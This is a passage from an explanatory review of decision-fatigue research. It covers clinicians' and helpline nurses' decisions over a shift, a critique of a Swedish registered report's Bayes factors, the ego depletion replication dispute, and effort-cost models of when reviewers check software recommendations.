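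The same team had earlier found that influenza vaccination fell from about 44% of patients in the morning to 32% at the end of the day. A prompt in the electronic record raised vaccination rates at all times of day, but Hsiang and colleagues say it is still unclear how to reduce the decline over the day.

### Surgery bookings and helpline referrals

Surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic booked operations for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift, but only 21.7% of those near the end, according to Linköping University (2019). Emil Persson, Gustav Tinghög and colleagues at the university studied 848 appointments with eight surgeons over 133 shifts. Tired surgeons might avoid booking an operation because they then have to complete a separate record and sometimes carry out tests such as an ECG.

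Nobody assessed which patients needed surgery, so the figures can't show whether the early or the late decisions were better. The average shift had only about six appointments, which seems too few for repeated decisions alone to halve the booking rate. The order of appointments could also explain the drop, if patients more likely to need surgery came first.

Helplines mostly avoid this problem, because nobody schedules the calls in advance. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline, to see how often nurses arranged for the caller to see another health professional the same day. The odds of a same-day referral rose by 5.5% with every call since the nurse's last break (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%). On average, the odds rose by 49% between the end of one break and the start of the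 next. The number of calls or hours since the start of the shift had no significant effect.

A same-day referral is the safest choice for the caller, but it uses more of the health service's resources. Allan and colleagues measured how often nurses chose it, not whether callers needed it. The result therefore shows another change in choices, towards caution, which could mean more unnecessary appointments, fewer missed emergencies or both.

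### Tired and fresh nurses on the same helpline

Persson and Tinghög later took part in a stricter test of decision fatigue, Andersson and colleagues' study of Swedish telephone nurses. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed and accepted its methods before the researchers had access to the data. They used earlier records to find fair comparisons, then applied the same comparisons to new records from the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

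The main comparison was between nurses on overlapping shifts. Between 1pm and 5pm on weekdays, nurses who had started between 6am and 9am worked alongside nurses who had started at 1pm or later. A computer gave each free nurse the next caller in the queue, so both groups answered calls from the same pool of patients. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. The same nurses generally worked both kinds of shift, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much in skill or experience.

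The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. They counted a gap of 8 to 40 minutes between calls as a break, and included only breaks with at least five calls in quick succession on each side.

Two predictions about tired nurses came from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather less information when thinking takes more effort. The first was that tired nurses would more often choose their usual urgency rating, the one they gave most often for that type of complaint. The second was that they would give higher ratings on average, on a scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately").

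The table shows the results of the four main tests. An odds ratio above 1 or a positive d would support the predictions.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of fatigue (95% credible interval) | Published Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning against afternoon shift | Choosing the usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning against afternoon shift | Average urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
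| Before against after a break | Choosing the usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before against after a break | Average urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

The effects in the shift comparison were in the predicted direction but very small, and the effects around breaks were in the opposite direction.

The study's records cover 231,076 calls, but even the largest of its main tests used only about 4% of them, so the total gives a misleading impression of the study's precision. The researchers had good reason to exclude the rest, because most calls came at times when they could not fairly compare tired nurses with fresh ones.

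### How the raw records could mislead

A less careful analysis of the same records would have seemed to confirm decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8am, 19.3% around 6pm and 21.1% around midnight, so the odds of that rating rose by more than half between 8am and midnight. On afternoon and night shifts, nurses also seemed to give it more often as they took more calls.

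But Andersson and colleagues show in their supplement that the mix of callers' problems also changed with the hour. Clinic opening hours may matter too. When the researchers compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, most of the difference disappeared.

Call length is also easy to misread as evidence of decision fatigue. In the shift comparison, tired nurses' calls were about 15 seconds shorter than fresh nurses' calls, but in the break comparison, calls before a break were about 16 seconds longer than calls after it. A researcher could take either result as a sign of fatigue, by attributing shorter calls to less effort or longer calls to slower thinking. Andersson and colleagues had therefore decided in advance not to count call length as evidence either way.

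### How strong is the evidence against an effect?

The Bayes factors in the table depend heavily on how large an effect the researchers expected if fatigue did matter, so they may be less decisive than they look. Andersson and colleagues expressed that expectation as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible effects. They used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

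The prior is far too wide for the urgency scale, which only runs from 0 to 4. It assigns a probability of about 69% to effects larger than the entire scale. That leaves very little probability for small effects, which tilts the result towards no effect.

With a normal prior, the Bayes factor for an effect in either direction is approximately:

BF = √[s² / (s² + τ²)] × exp[(z² / 2) × τ² / (s² + τ²)]

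Here s is the standard error of the estimate, τ is the standard deviation of the prior, and z is the estimate divided by s. For an effect in the predicted direction only, this number is multiplied by twice the share of the normal curve below z.

In the shift comparison, tired nurses' ratings were 0.071 points higher, with a standard error of 0.038, so z is about 1.87. With a prior scale of τ = 10, the one-sided Bayes factor is about 0.04, close to the published 0.045, which the table gives as "22 to 1 for no effect".

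A more sensible prior would reflect the effect the researchers designed the study to detect, a d of 0.20, or about 0.28 points on the urgency scale. With τ = 0.28, the Bayes factor is about 1.4 in favour of an effect, which is almost no evidence either way. Andersson and colleagues did not publish this Bayes factor; it is recalculated from their estimate and standard error.

The other three tests still favour no effect after the same adjustment, but less strongly. The factors in favour of no effect are about 2 to 1 for choosing the usual rating in the shift comparison, about 11 to 1 for choosing the usual rating around breaks, and about 15 to 1 for average urgency around breaks.

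The original prior would also have hidden fairly clear effects. Even if the shift comparison had given an estimate 2.5 times its standard error, which is significant by an ordinary test, the Bayes factor would still have favoured no effect by about 6 to 1. The researchers simulated their design beforehand with a much narrower prior, so the simulations could not reveal this problem.

The credible interval is firmer evidence because it depends much less on the prior. For urgency in the shift comparison, it indicates that an effect above a d of about 0.10 is unlikely, half of what the researchers had planned for. An effect of that size would equal one call in seven getting a rating one step higher. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on average ratings over a shift, but it can't rule out a small one.

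The tests are also weak evidence about accuracy. If tired nurses overrated the urgency of some calls and underrated it for others, the average rating might not change. The researchers did not know how urgent each call really was, so they could not count either kind of mistake.

### Why the Scottish and Swedish results differ

In the Scottish helpline study, Allan and colleagues found no significant effect of hours since the shift began, and the shift comparison in the Swedish helpline study likewise found a very small effect at most. The Swedish comparison is a poor test of the Scottish finding about breaks, because a nurse who started at 7am may have just come back from lunch.

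The two studies do conflict over breaks. Scottish nurses became more cautious as a break approached, while Swedish nurses' ratings were, if anything, slightly less urgent before a break than after it. The Scottish rise of 5.5% in the odds per call converts to a d of about 0.03 by the method Glöckner used for the parole study. If the Swedish calls before a break were, on average, only two calls further from the last rest than the calls after it, an effect of that size would make urgency about 0.06 standard deviations higher before the break, but the upper limit of the Swedish interval is 0.02.

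This calculation is rough, because the Scottish study measured same-day referrals and the Swedish study measured average urgency. The Swedish researchers also had to infer breaks from gaps in the call records, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. If so, they were less rested than the researchers assumed, which would make any effect harder to detect. In the Scottish study, busy periods might have delayed breaks and also brought in sicker callers, which could create an effect without fatigue.

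Julia Allan, who worked on the Scottish study, reviewed the Swedish one for *Communications Psychology*. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, Allan saw the plan before the researchers had the new data and helped to change it. The researchers originally predicted that tired nurses would choose both the highest and the lowest urgency ratings more often. Allan objected that tired nurses would not start sending ambulances to people with moderate symptoms, but might be somewhat more cautious than usual. The researchers then predicted a gradual rise in urgency instead. After seeing the results, Allan called the study elegantly designed and agreed that the data justified its conclusions. Allan's involvement makes it hard to argue that the researchers set up an unfair test.

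Allan questioned the researchers' dismissal of other evidence. He asked why the number of calls nurses had taken could not be used to measure fatigue, since it should not simply follow the time of day if nurses start work at different times. The researchers replied that most shifts start within two or three short periods, so the number of calls still rises with the time of day. They accepted that an analysis could probably correct for this, but said it would compare nurses whose time at work differed by only an hour or two.

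Allan also pointed to decisions where the mix of patients should matter less, such as washing hands on entering a ward or prescribing statins. The researchers agreed that the time of day is a bigger problem in some settings than in others. Their explanation for the pattern in the helpline records therefore doesn't justify dismissing every study that relies on the time of day.

Allan also asked about the decision support software that guided the Swedish nurses through a caller's symptoms. Nurses on the comparable British service use similar software. It could keep ratings steady when nurses are tired by making each decision easier and leaving less room for variation. Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the Swedish nurses used the software, so they could not have detected whether tired nurses followed it more closely than rested ones or ignored it more often.

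Andersson and colleagues conclude that general concerns about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy "in healthcare or elsewhere". This conclusion is too broad for a study of one kind of decision at three units of one helpline. After Allan's comments, they added that policy may still need to address related problems such as boredom and lack of motivation.

### Reviews of the clinical studies

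*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. The quantitative tests covered diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment, and 45% of them showed significant decision fatigue effects. The reviewers also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

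If fatigue had no effect and every test were sound, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant. Instead, 45% were, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But many of these studies could have found an effect without any fatigue, as the raw Swedish records show. Researchers may also publish positive results more readily, or decide what counts as fatigue after seeing the data. On the other hand, small studies can miss real effects, so the other 55% of tests do not prove that fatigue is harmless. Counting significant results can't settle the question, because it gives weak and strong studies equal weight.

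Very few researchers have measured fatigue itself. *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), a review of research on doctors, included 25 empirical papers, only one of which measured decision fatigue directly. The others inferred it from its supposed causes or effects. Andersson and colleagues did not ask nurses how tired they felt either, partly because asking would have made the study much smaller.

*Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* reports interviews with five GPs and five advanced nurse practitioners, who said they noticed decision fatigue during shifts and deliberately used strategies to keep their decisions steady. This is compatible with the Swedish results, because nurses may become tired after six hours but work harder to compensate, or the tiredness may not affect their ratings. Ten interviews can't show which explanation is right, or whether the strategies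 work.

### Workload at the moment

Some of what looks like fatigue may come from having too much to do at once. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, studied 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days. They looked for days with events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other or letting a patient's blood sugar fall too low. These events were not significantly more common after more consecutive workdays (odds ratio 1.02 per day, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09), but each additional patient a doctor saw in a day raised the odds of an event by 10.7%.

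Most of that increase may have occurred simply because more patients mean more chances for an event, as with the Houston pharmacists' errors per shift. At least one event occurred on 22.8% of days, and the median doctor saw 13 patients a day. At those rates, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds of an event that day by about 9% even if the risk per patient stayed the same. The study is therefore weak evidence that busy doctors made worse decisions about each patient.

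Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, measured workload more precisely, using 76,001 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They predicted how much work each patient would require, based on information available before a doctor became involved, such as the main complaint and vital signs. A doctor's load was the total predicted work for all the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes.

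Doctors generally took the next patient on a shared list, so their load when they saw a particular patient depended largely on who else had happened to arrive. Handel and colleagues also adjusted for the time of day, the hours since the shift began and the hours until it ended, so their results are about load rather than time on task.

When their load was in the highest fifth, doctors ordered about 9% more diagnostic tests at a time than when it was in the lowest fifth. Orders for the 25 most common tests rose by about 18%, while orders for rarer tests fell by about 17%. Handel and colleagues think that busy doctors replace thinking with testing, ordering standard tests because they have less time to work out which specific test suits a case. Orders for medication, which should require less thought, did not change.

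Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a patient when their load was in the highest tenth than in the lowest. The patients they admitted because of a high load seemed healthier than most admitted patients, and readmissions within 30 days did not measurably change. Some of the extra admissions were therefore probably unnecessary, which would mean that high load made decisions worse, not just different.

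The admission result is less reliable than the results for tests because it is based on the highest load the doctor reached during the patient's visit. The load has more time to peak during a longer visit, and patients who need admission may stay longer.

Researchers have also attributed the opposite pattern to fatigue. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, a study of 20 outpatient doctors, found that the group tended to order fewer tests per patient in the last hour of the day than in the first. The researchers suggested that tired doctors avoid extra tasks. Both results could be real, since a doctor can be tired without being busy.

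Handel and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which David Chan found that emergency doctors took on fewer patients near the end of their shifts. Their workload may therefore fall just as they become most tired, so a study that records only the hour could miss the effects of both.

The difference also affects what a hospital should do. Handel and colleagues simulated a rule that sent each new patient to the doctor with the lowest load at the time. They estimated that the rule would reduce diagnostic tests by about 18% and admissions by about 7%, with the same doctors on duty. They assumed that nothing else about the department would change, so the real reductions could be smaller.

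## Ego depletion and the effort-cost accounts that compete with it

Danziger and colleagues tried to explain the parole rulings with ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource and each judgment leaves a reviewer with a little less of it for the next. The main rivals are effort-cost accounts, in which tired people can still do the work but find it more burdensome, so they do less of it unless it seems worthwhile. The difference matters to employers because a reviewer who can no longer check recommendations needs rest, while one who is only less willing to check them may just need a better reason to do so.

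### The theory and its standard experiment

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues introduced ego depletion theory in 1998. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls getting the idea from older studies in which self-control seemed to wear out. Navy personnel watching sonar screens could not keep up their attention indefinitely, even though a missed submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He began to suspect that self-control runs on some kind of energy.

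Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, say the acts of self-control supposed to use up the resource include controlling impulses, overriding habits and making choices. Ego depletion is connected to decision fatigue because the theory counts making choices as self-control.

The standard ego depletion experiment has two tasks. Half of the participants start with a task that demands self-control, and the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second, different task that also demands self-control. If the first group does worse on it, researchers call the difference a depletion effect. The second task has to be different because people may do worse on a repeated task simply from boredom, whereas depleting a general resource should worsen performance on any task that uses it.

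The 1998 paper reported four such experiments. Baumgart and Rahal's *Ego Depletion* describes the first as a test of resisting temptation. Hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies and radishes. Those who had to eat only the radishes later gave up sooner on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution.

### How publication bias inflated the effect

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 published tests of ego depletion in a meta-analysis and found an average effect size of d = 0.62, which means the average depleted person does worse than about 73% of people who are not depleted.

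Carter and McCullough had failed to produce the effect in their own laboratory, so they reexamined the 198 tests and found that 151 were statistically significant. Given the sample sizes, even a real effect of about 0.6 should have produced only about 110 to 125 significant results. The most likely explanation is that researchers and journals had left many nonsignificant results unpublished.

They then estimated what the effect would be without this bias. Small studies give imprecise results, so they reach significance only when the effect happens to look large. If only significant results appear in print, the small studies will show bigger effects than the large ones. Carter and McCullough fitted a line to this relationship:

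d = b₀ + b₁ × SE

Here SE is the standard error of a study's d, which is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants, and b₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Their estimate of b₀ was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.02), which can't be distinguished from zero. Their estimate of b₁ was 2.72, so the line gives a d of about 0.60 for a study with 60 people and 0.17 for one with 400.

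The corrected figure depends on the method. A version of the formula that uses the square of the standard error gives 0.25. Carter and McCullough preferred the lower estimate because, in simulations, the squared version overestimates the effect when there is none. But the version they preferred tends to underestimate a real effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) defended the effect in a reply, *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”*. Blázquez, Botella and Suero (2017) later noted in *The Debate on the Ego-Depletion Effect* that the different methods had not converged. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence that the published effect was too large, but weaker evidence that the true effect is zero.

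Only eight of the 198 tests asked people to make choices in the second task, the outcome closest to a reviewer's work. These tests were larger than the others, with about 160 participants each, and their average d was only 0.24 before correction. The corrected estimate was 0.06, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Eight tests are too few for the correction to be reliable, but they offer little support for the idea that a depleted person chooses differently.

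### The replications in many laboratories

Statistical corrections can't replace new data, so psychologists ran the same experiments in many laboratories at once, with methods and analyses fixed in advance. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) was the first of these projects. In the first task, participants saw words on a screen and pressed a button only if the word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. The second task measured how much their reaction times varied. According to the magazine Discover, researchers at 22 of the 23 laboratories expected at least a small effect beforehand, so the project was not run by sceptics.

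| Project | Laboratories | Participants | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |
| Project led by Junhua Dang, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 (statistically significant) |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

In a 2021 project led by Junhua Dang, participants first did a Stroop task, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The ego depletion effect rose to 0.16 when the team excluded participants who might have answered the second task at random.

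The largest project was Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and each laboratory used one of two versions. In one version, people spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" in a text. For another eight minutes, half of them continued, while the other half applied complicated rules about neighbouring vowels. The researchers then measured how long people kept trying to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. In the other version, people spent five minutes writing a story, half of them without using the letters A and N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

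The main analysis found no significant effect. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of about 0.30, the size the team had specified beforehand.

This analysis excluded 30% of participants, mostly for reasons such as making too many errors in the crossing-out task, speaking a different first language or using a phone. When the team included everyone, the effect was significant but tiny (d = 0.08), and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. The team had not planned to rely on this analysis. In a separate, planned analysis of how long people kept tracing, depleted participants gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of about 16.5 minutes. Accuracy on the watermelon questions hardly differed between the groups (d = 0.01). A loss of persistence without a loss of accuracy would fit the effort-cost accounts better than the resource theory, but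 it could also be a chance result among several comparisons.

Weighting the three projects by their precision gives an average d of about 0.07. If reviewers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of that size would lower the average catch rate by 0.7 points. Other large tests also give little support to the theory. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2018) analysed data from more than 2,000 people and found that a depleting task did not affect how long they persisted with anagrams.

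### Was the 2016 task a fair test?

In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) argued that the first large replication did not test their theory. They had suggested several established procedures, but the organisers needed tasks that ran on a computer and did not depend on language or culture. Under pressure to find something, the two then suggested a recent procedure that neither of their laboratories had used.

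Their main complaint was that the 2016 version of the letter task gave participants no impulse to override. In the usual version, people first cross out every "e" until it becomes a habit, then have to resist the habit. The 2016 version left out the first stage. They also pointed out that participants found the task frustrating but not tiring. A reanalysis by Dang suggested that within the depletion group, those who reported more fatigue did worse on the second task.

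Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, answered that people under time pressure do feel an urge to respond to any "e" they see, and have to hold back while they apply the rules. Earlier studies had reported depletion with similar tasks that also lacked the habit stage, and with tasks of similar length. They accepted that longer tasks might matter, and said they still believed in ego depletion as something like ordinary mental fatigue, but they doubted that a short task could produce it.

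The 2021 project, which Vohs helped to lead, addressed the main complaint about the 2016 study. One of its two versions included the seven minutes of habit-forming that the 2016 study had left out. That version produced a d of 0.12, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.24. If the omission had caused the 2016 result, the effect should have been much larger.

A more serious objection is that the demanding tasks may not have tired people much. In the 2021 project, these tasks felt much harder than the easy ones (d = 1.64), but people who did them rated their fatigue only slightly higher, at 3.3 instead of 2.9 on a seven-point scale. The depletion effect was larger among those who said the task had tired them, as in Dang's reanalysis. However, participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so those who had struggled with it may have concluded that they were tired.

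Counting only the experiments in which people reported fatigue is also risky. Nobody can measure the resource itself, and Baumeister and Vohs accept that people usually can't report its loss. If researchers treat a missing effect as proof that the task wasn't depleting, no experiment can count against the theory. Lurquin and Miyake (2017), in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis*, argue that more replications won't settle the dispute until researchers resolve such conceptual problems. Englert and Bertrams (2021) based the conclusion in their title, *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, on the 36-laboratory project.

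### The dispute since 2024

*Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that Baumeister co-wrote, calls the replicability of ego depletion "well established". It also recommends longer and stronger tasks to make sure people are tired.

The best evidence for this advice came a year later, in *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a flash that naturally draws the eye, and then did a task in which they had to hold back a response on some trials. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the depleted group did worse on the second task, with a d of 0.31 to 0.35, and the effect varied very little between samples.

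Baumeister considers the theory of ego depletion proven. He argues that ego depletion may be the best replicated finding in social psychology, with hundreds of positive results and almost none in the opposite direction. If the positive results were due to chance, he writes, just as many studies should have found that depletion improves performance.

That argument fails if researchers and journals select which results to publish. Carter and McCullough describe a simulation in which the true effect was zero, but selective publication and flexible analysis produced an average d of 0.48. Opposite findings did appear in the project by Vohs and colleagues, where nobody could select the results. Thirteen of its 36 laboratories found slightly better performance in the depleted group. Baumeister also says an editor had the positive analysis from a mixed replication buried in a supplement. If he means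 this project, the complaint is overstated, because the paper's abstract reports the significant result for the full sample.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, once a leading researcher on ego depletion and now a critic, accepts the 2025 result but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the original theory was about brief acts such as refusing a cookie, whereas the new effect took 40 minutes of hard work to produce. In his view, the result does not validate the many older studies that used short tasks, and each of their claims needs a new test. Inzlicht discloses that he has worked with Dang.

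The two sides now largely agree on the facts. Baumeister calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue", and both sides think a few minutes of effort is too little to cause it. They still disagree about whether the older findings can be trusted. Both also cite as real-life evidence the finding that doctors prescribe more antibiotics late in the day, although the much larger study of Israeli military doctors did not find this.

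Length may not be the reason for the larger effect, because the 2025 experiment also used different tasks from the earlier projects. Only a study that varies the length of a single task could isolate the effect of length. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) tested whether the cost of combining an attention task with a more demanding one would grow with time on task, and found no evidence of depletion.

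### From minutes in a laboratory to an eight-hour shift

The failed replications rule out a strong version of the theory, in which a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken whatever a person does next. Ego depletion is therefore a poor explanation for a reviewer becoming careless after ten minutes of checking. The replications also remove much of the support for using depletion to explain field data, so researchers who find a decline over a session can no longer treat depletion as an established cause.

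But the same experiments provide very little evidence about the seventh hour of a shift, because no participant worked long enough to become very tired. Extrapolating from the results doesn't help either. A straight line through a d of 0.07 after ten minutes and 0.33 after 35 minutes would reach about 5 after eight hours, which is implausibly large. Any real effect must level off at some point, which these experiments were too short to identify.

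A shift also differs from the experiments in ways that could make a decline larger or smaller. Reviewers have more practice than students who have just learned a task, and practised work should need less self-control. Reviewers also take breaks, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. But they keep doing the same work, so boredom can add to tiredness, and the two-task design deliberately excludes that boredom. Studies of people several hours into real work, such as the Swedish nurses, are therefore better evidence about shifts than any of the replications.

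### Fatigue as a higher cost of effort

Effort-cost accounts start from the observation that people avoid mental effort even when they are capable of it. On these accounts, fatigue makes effort feel more burdensome.

In one version, the cost of effort is an opportunity cost. Attention used to check a prescription can't be used for anything else, and effort feels unpleasant when something else seems more worthwhile. As the hours pass, another check seems less valuable while a rest or a conversation becomes more attractive, and the feeling of fatigue prompts the reviewer to switch.

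The theory that fatigue directs people towards better activities explains why tired people often recover as soon as they change to something they enjoy. *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections. First, the brain could switch to a better activity without creating a feeling of exhaustion. Second, people with burnout or depression are often too tired to enjoy the alternatives that fatigue is supposed to direct them towards.

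A more general theory, the expected value of control, treats mental effort as an investment. The brain compares levels of effort and picks the one with the highest net value:

net value of effort = Σ (probability of each outcome at that effort × value of the outcome) − cost of that effort

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Effort can drop because success has become less valuable, because effort has become less likely to bring success, or because the cost of effort has risen. The equation does not specify where the cost comes from. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021) notes that the cost need not reflect any limit on mental capacity, and Otto et al. (2026) write that neuroscientists still do not agree on an explanation for it.

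Rational inattention, the economic theory behind the predictions in the Swedish nurse study, applies the same reasoning to information. Before looking closely, a reviewer already has some idea of how likely a recommendation is to be wrong. Looking closely improves on that guess, but each bit of information has a price, λ. The theory's standard formula for the best response is:

odds of rejecting this recommendation = odds of rejecting recommendations in general × e^(benefit of rejecting this one ÷ λ)

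As λ increases, the second factor goes from dominating the decision to being close to 1, so the reviewer responds less to the individual case and treats every case more like the average one.

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a missed error causes a loss of 4 and a false rejection causes a loss of 1. The table shows the best policy as information becomes harder to obtain.

| Price of information (λ) | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected |
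|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 6% |
| 2 | 49% | 7% |
| 3 | 11% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Between the first two rows, the catch rate almost halves and false rejections rise slightly, so sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.9 to 1.4. The reviewer could still tell the cases apart by looking closely but no longer does so, which is why a fall in sensitivity does not prove a loss of ability.

### When is a check worth making?

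A simpler rule covers the case where a reviewer either checks a recommendation or accepts it unread. Checking is worthwhile if:

error rate × loss from a missed error × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time, a missed error does 100 units of harm, and a check catches 70% of errors. Each check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 100 × 0.7 = 1.4 units of harm. A fresh reviewer, for whom the effort of a check is equivalent to 1 unit of harm, will check. If fatigue raises that effort to 1.5 units, the reviewer stops checking, and the catch rate drops from 70% to zero.

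| Error rate | Expected gain | Fresh (cost 1) | Tired (cost 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |
| 2% | 1.4 | Checks | Doesn't check |
| 10% | 7.0 | Checks | Checks |

With an error rate of 10%, the same rise in effort cost changes nothing, because the reviewer still checks when tired. It also changes nothing at 1%, because the reviewer would not check even when fresh. Fatigue therefore matters most when the software is usually right but still errs often enough that the gain from checking is close to the effort cost. In this example, fatigue changes behaviour only if the error rate is between about 1.4% and 2.1%.

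The pill-checking model that Lester and colleagues used is normally wrong about 1.5% of the time, which is inside this range, but in their experiment it was wrong 21% of the time. At 21%, the expected gain is 14.7, and even a very tired pharmacist should keep checking. If the rule is right, an experiment with that many errors could miss a large effect of fatigue.

Real reviewers do not follow the rule exactly, because they can check partially and have to guess the error rate from experience. The rule also uses the loss as the reviewer sees it, which may be smaller than the harm to a patient. If the reviewer weights a missed error at 60 instead of 100, the gain falls to 0.84, and checking isn't worthwhile even at the start of the shift.

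The rule can also describe fatigue as a loss of ability, which lowers the chance of catching an error. Suppose fatigue reduces that chance from 70% to 40% and leaves the cost at 1. At an error rate of 2%, the gain falls to 0.8 and the reviewer stops checking, just as when the cost rises. The two explanations predict different results at an error rate of 10%. Both reviewers keep checking, but the one who has lost ability catches only 40% of errors, while the one whose cost has risen still catches 70%.

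### A day of hard mental work

The strongest laboratory evidence for rising effort costs comes from a 2022 experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, in which 40 people worked for six and a quarter hours with only short breaks. Letters appeared on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, participants classified each letter by a rule that depended on its colour. In the other, they said whether it matched an earlier letter. For 24 participants, the rule changed often and the earlier letter was three places back. The other 16 did easy versions, in which the rule changed rarely and the earlier letter was one place back. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of hard work from the effects of boredom and time.

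After each short block of letters, participants chose between a small reward with a minor drawback and €50 with a larger one. The drawback could be a delay, a further half hour of mental work, half an hour of cycling, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers adjusted the small rewards so that each person chose them about half the time in the morning.

During the day, the group with the hard tasks shifted towards options that involved less delay or less of either kind of effort, while the other group did not. There was no similar shift for risk. Wiehler and colleagues attribute this pattern to a rise in the cost of mental control, which people need for waiting and working but not for a lottery.

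Accuracy on the letter tasks fell slightly in both groups, but no faster in the group with the hard tasks. Everyone earned money for correct answers, so continued effort had a clear benefit. An effort-cost account predicts this result, which is a problem for any theory in which hours of hard work use up the ability to concentrate. Both groups also reported the same increase in fatigue, so asking people how tired they feel may not reveal the change in their choices.

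The researchers also looked for a physical source of the effort cost. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that measures chemicals in the brain, to track glutamate, which nerve cells use as a signal and which can be harmful in excess. By the end of the day, the group with the hard tasks had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in mental control. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that the brain raises the cost of further effort to keep glutamate from building up.

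This part of the study is much less certain. Glutamate concentrations differed mainly because they fell in the easy group, which the researchers had not expected. A separate measure, of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved, rose in the hard group and was correlated with the shift in choices (r = 0.43). The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations and that some other substance linked to glutamate could be responsible.

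Earlier work by the same laboratory gives some support to the change in choices. Pessiglione (2024), who led both projects, describes a 2016 study in which hard mental work also made people choose more impulsively without affecting their performance. No independent laboratory seems to have repeated the full day-long experiment. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* also links glutamate to people's willingness to make a mental effort, but it compared individuals rather than tracking changes over a working day, and it examined another part of the frontal lobe. In his summary for a February 2026 seminar, Pessiglione writes that there is "still no mature theory of cognitive fatigue" (CNRS, *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue*, 2026).

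The experiment suggests that tired people may stay accurate when each correct answer has a clear reward, but choose the easier option when the benefit is harder to judge. Checking software that is nearly always right is probably closer to the second situation. However, nobody in the experiment reviewed any advice, and preferring a smaller reward without extra work is reasonable after a long day, whereas accepting a prescription without reading it is not.

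### Incentives and breaks

Baumeister found early on that a good incentive, such as more money, restored depleted people's performance but left them even more depleted afterwards. This could not happen if the resource were exhausted, so he changed the theory to say that people save what remains of it instead of running out. Wiehler and colleagues likewise cite evidence that higher pay tends to improve performance even in exhausted people.

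The revised theory is much harder to distinguish from an effort-cost account. In the checking example, raising the value of a caught error from 100 to 150 lifts the expected gain to 2.1, above the tired reviewer's effort cost of 1.5. Both theories predict that checking will then resume. A better test is what reviewers do after the bonus ends.

| | Exhausted resource | Saved resource | Opportunity cost | Build-up in the brain |
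|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a bonus | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| After the bonus ends | No change | Worse than without it | Back to the earlier level | Worse than without it |
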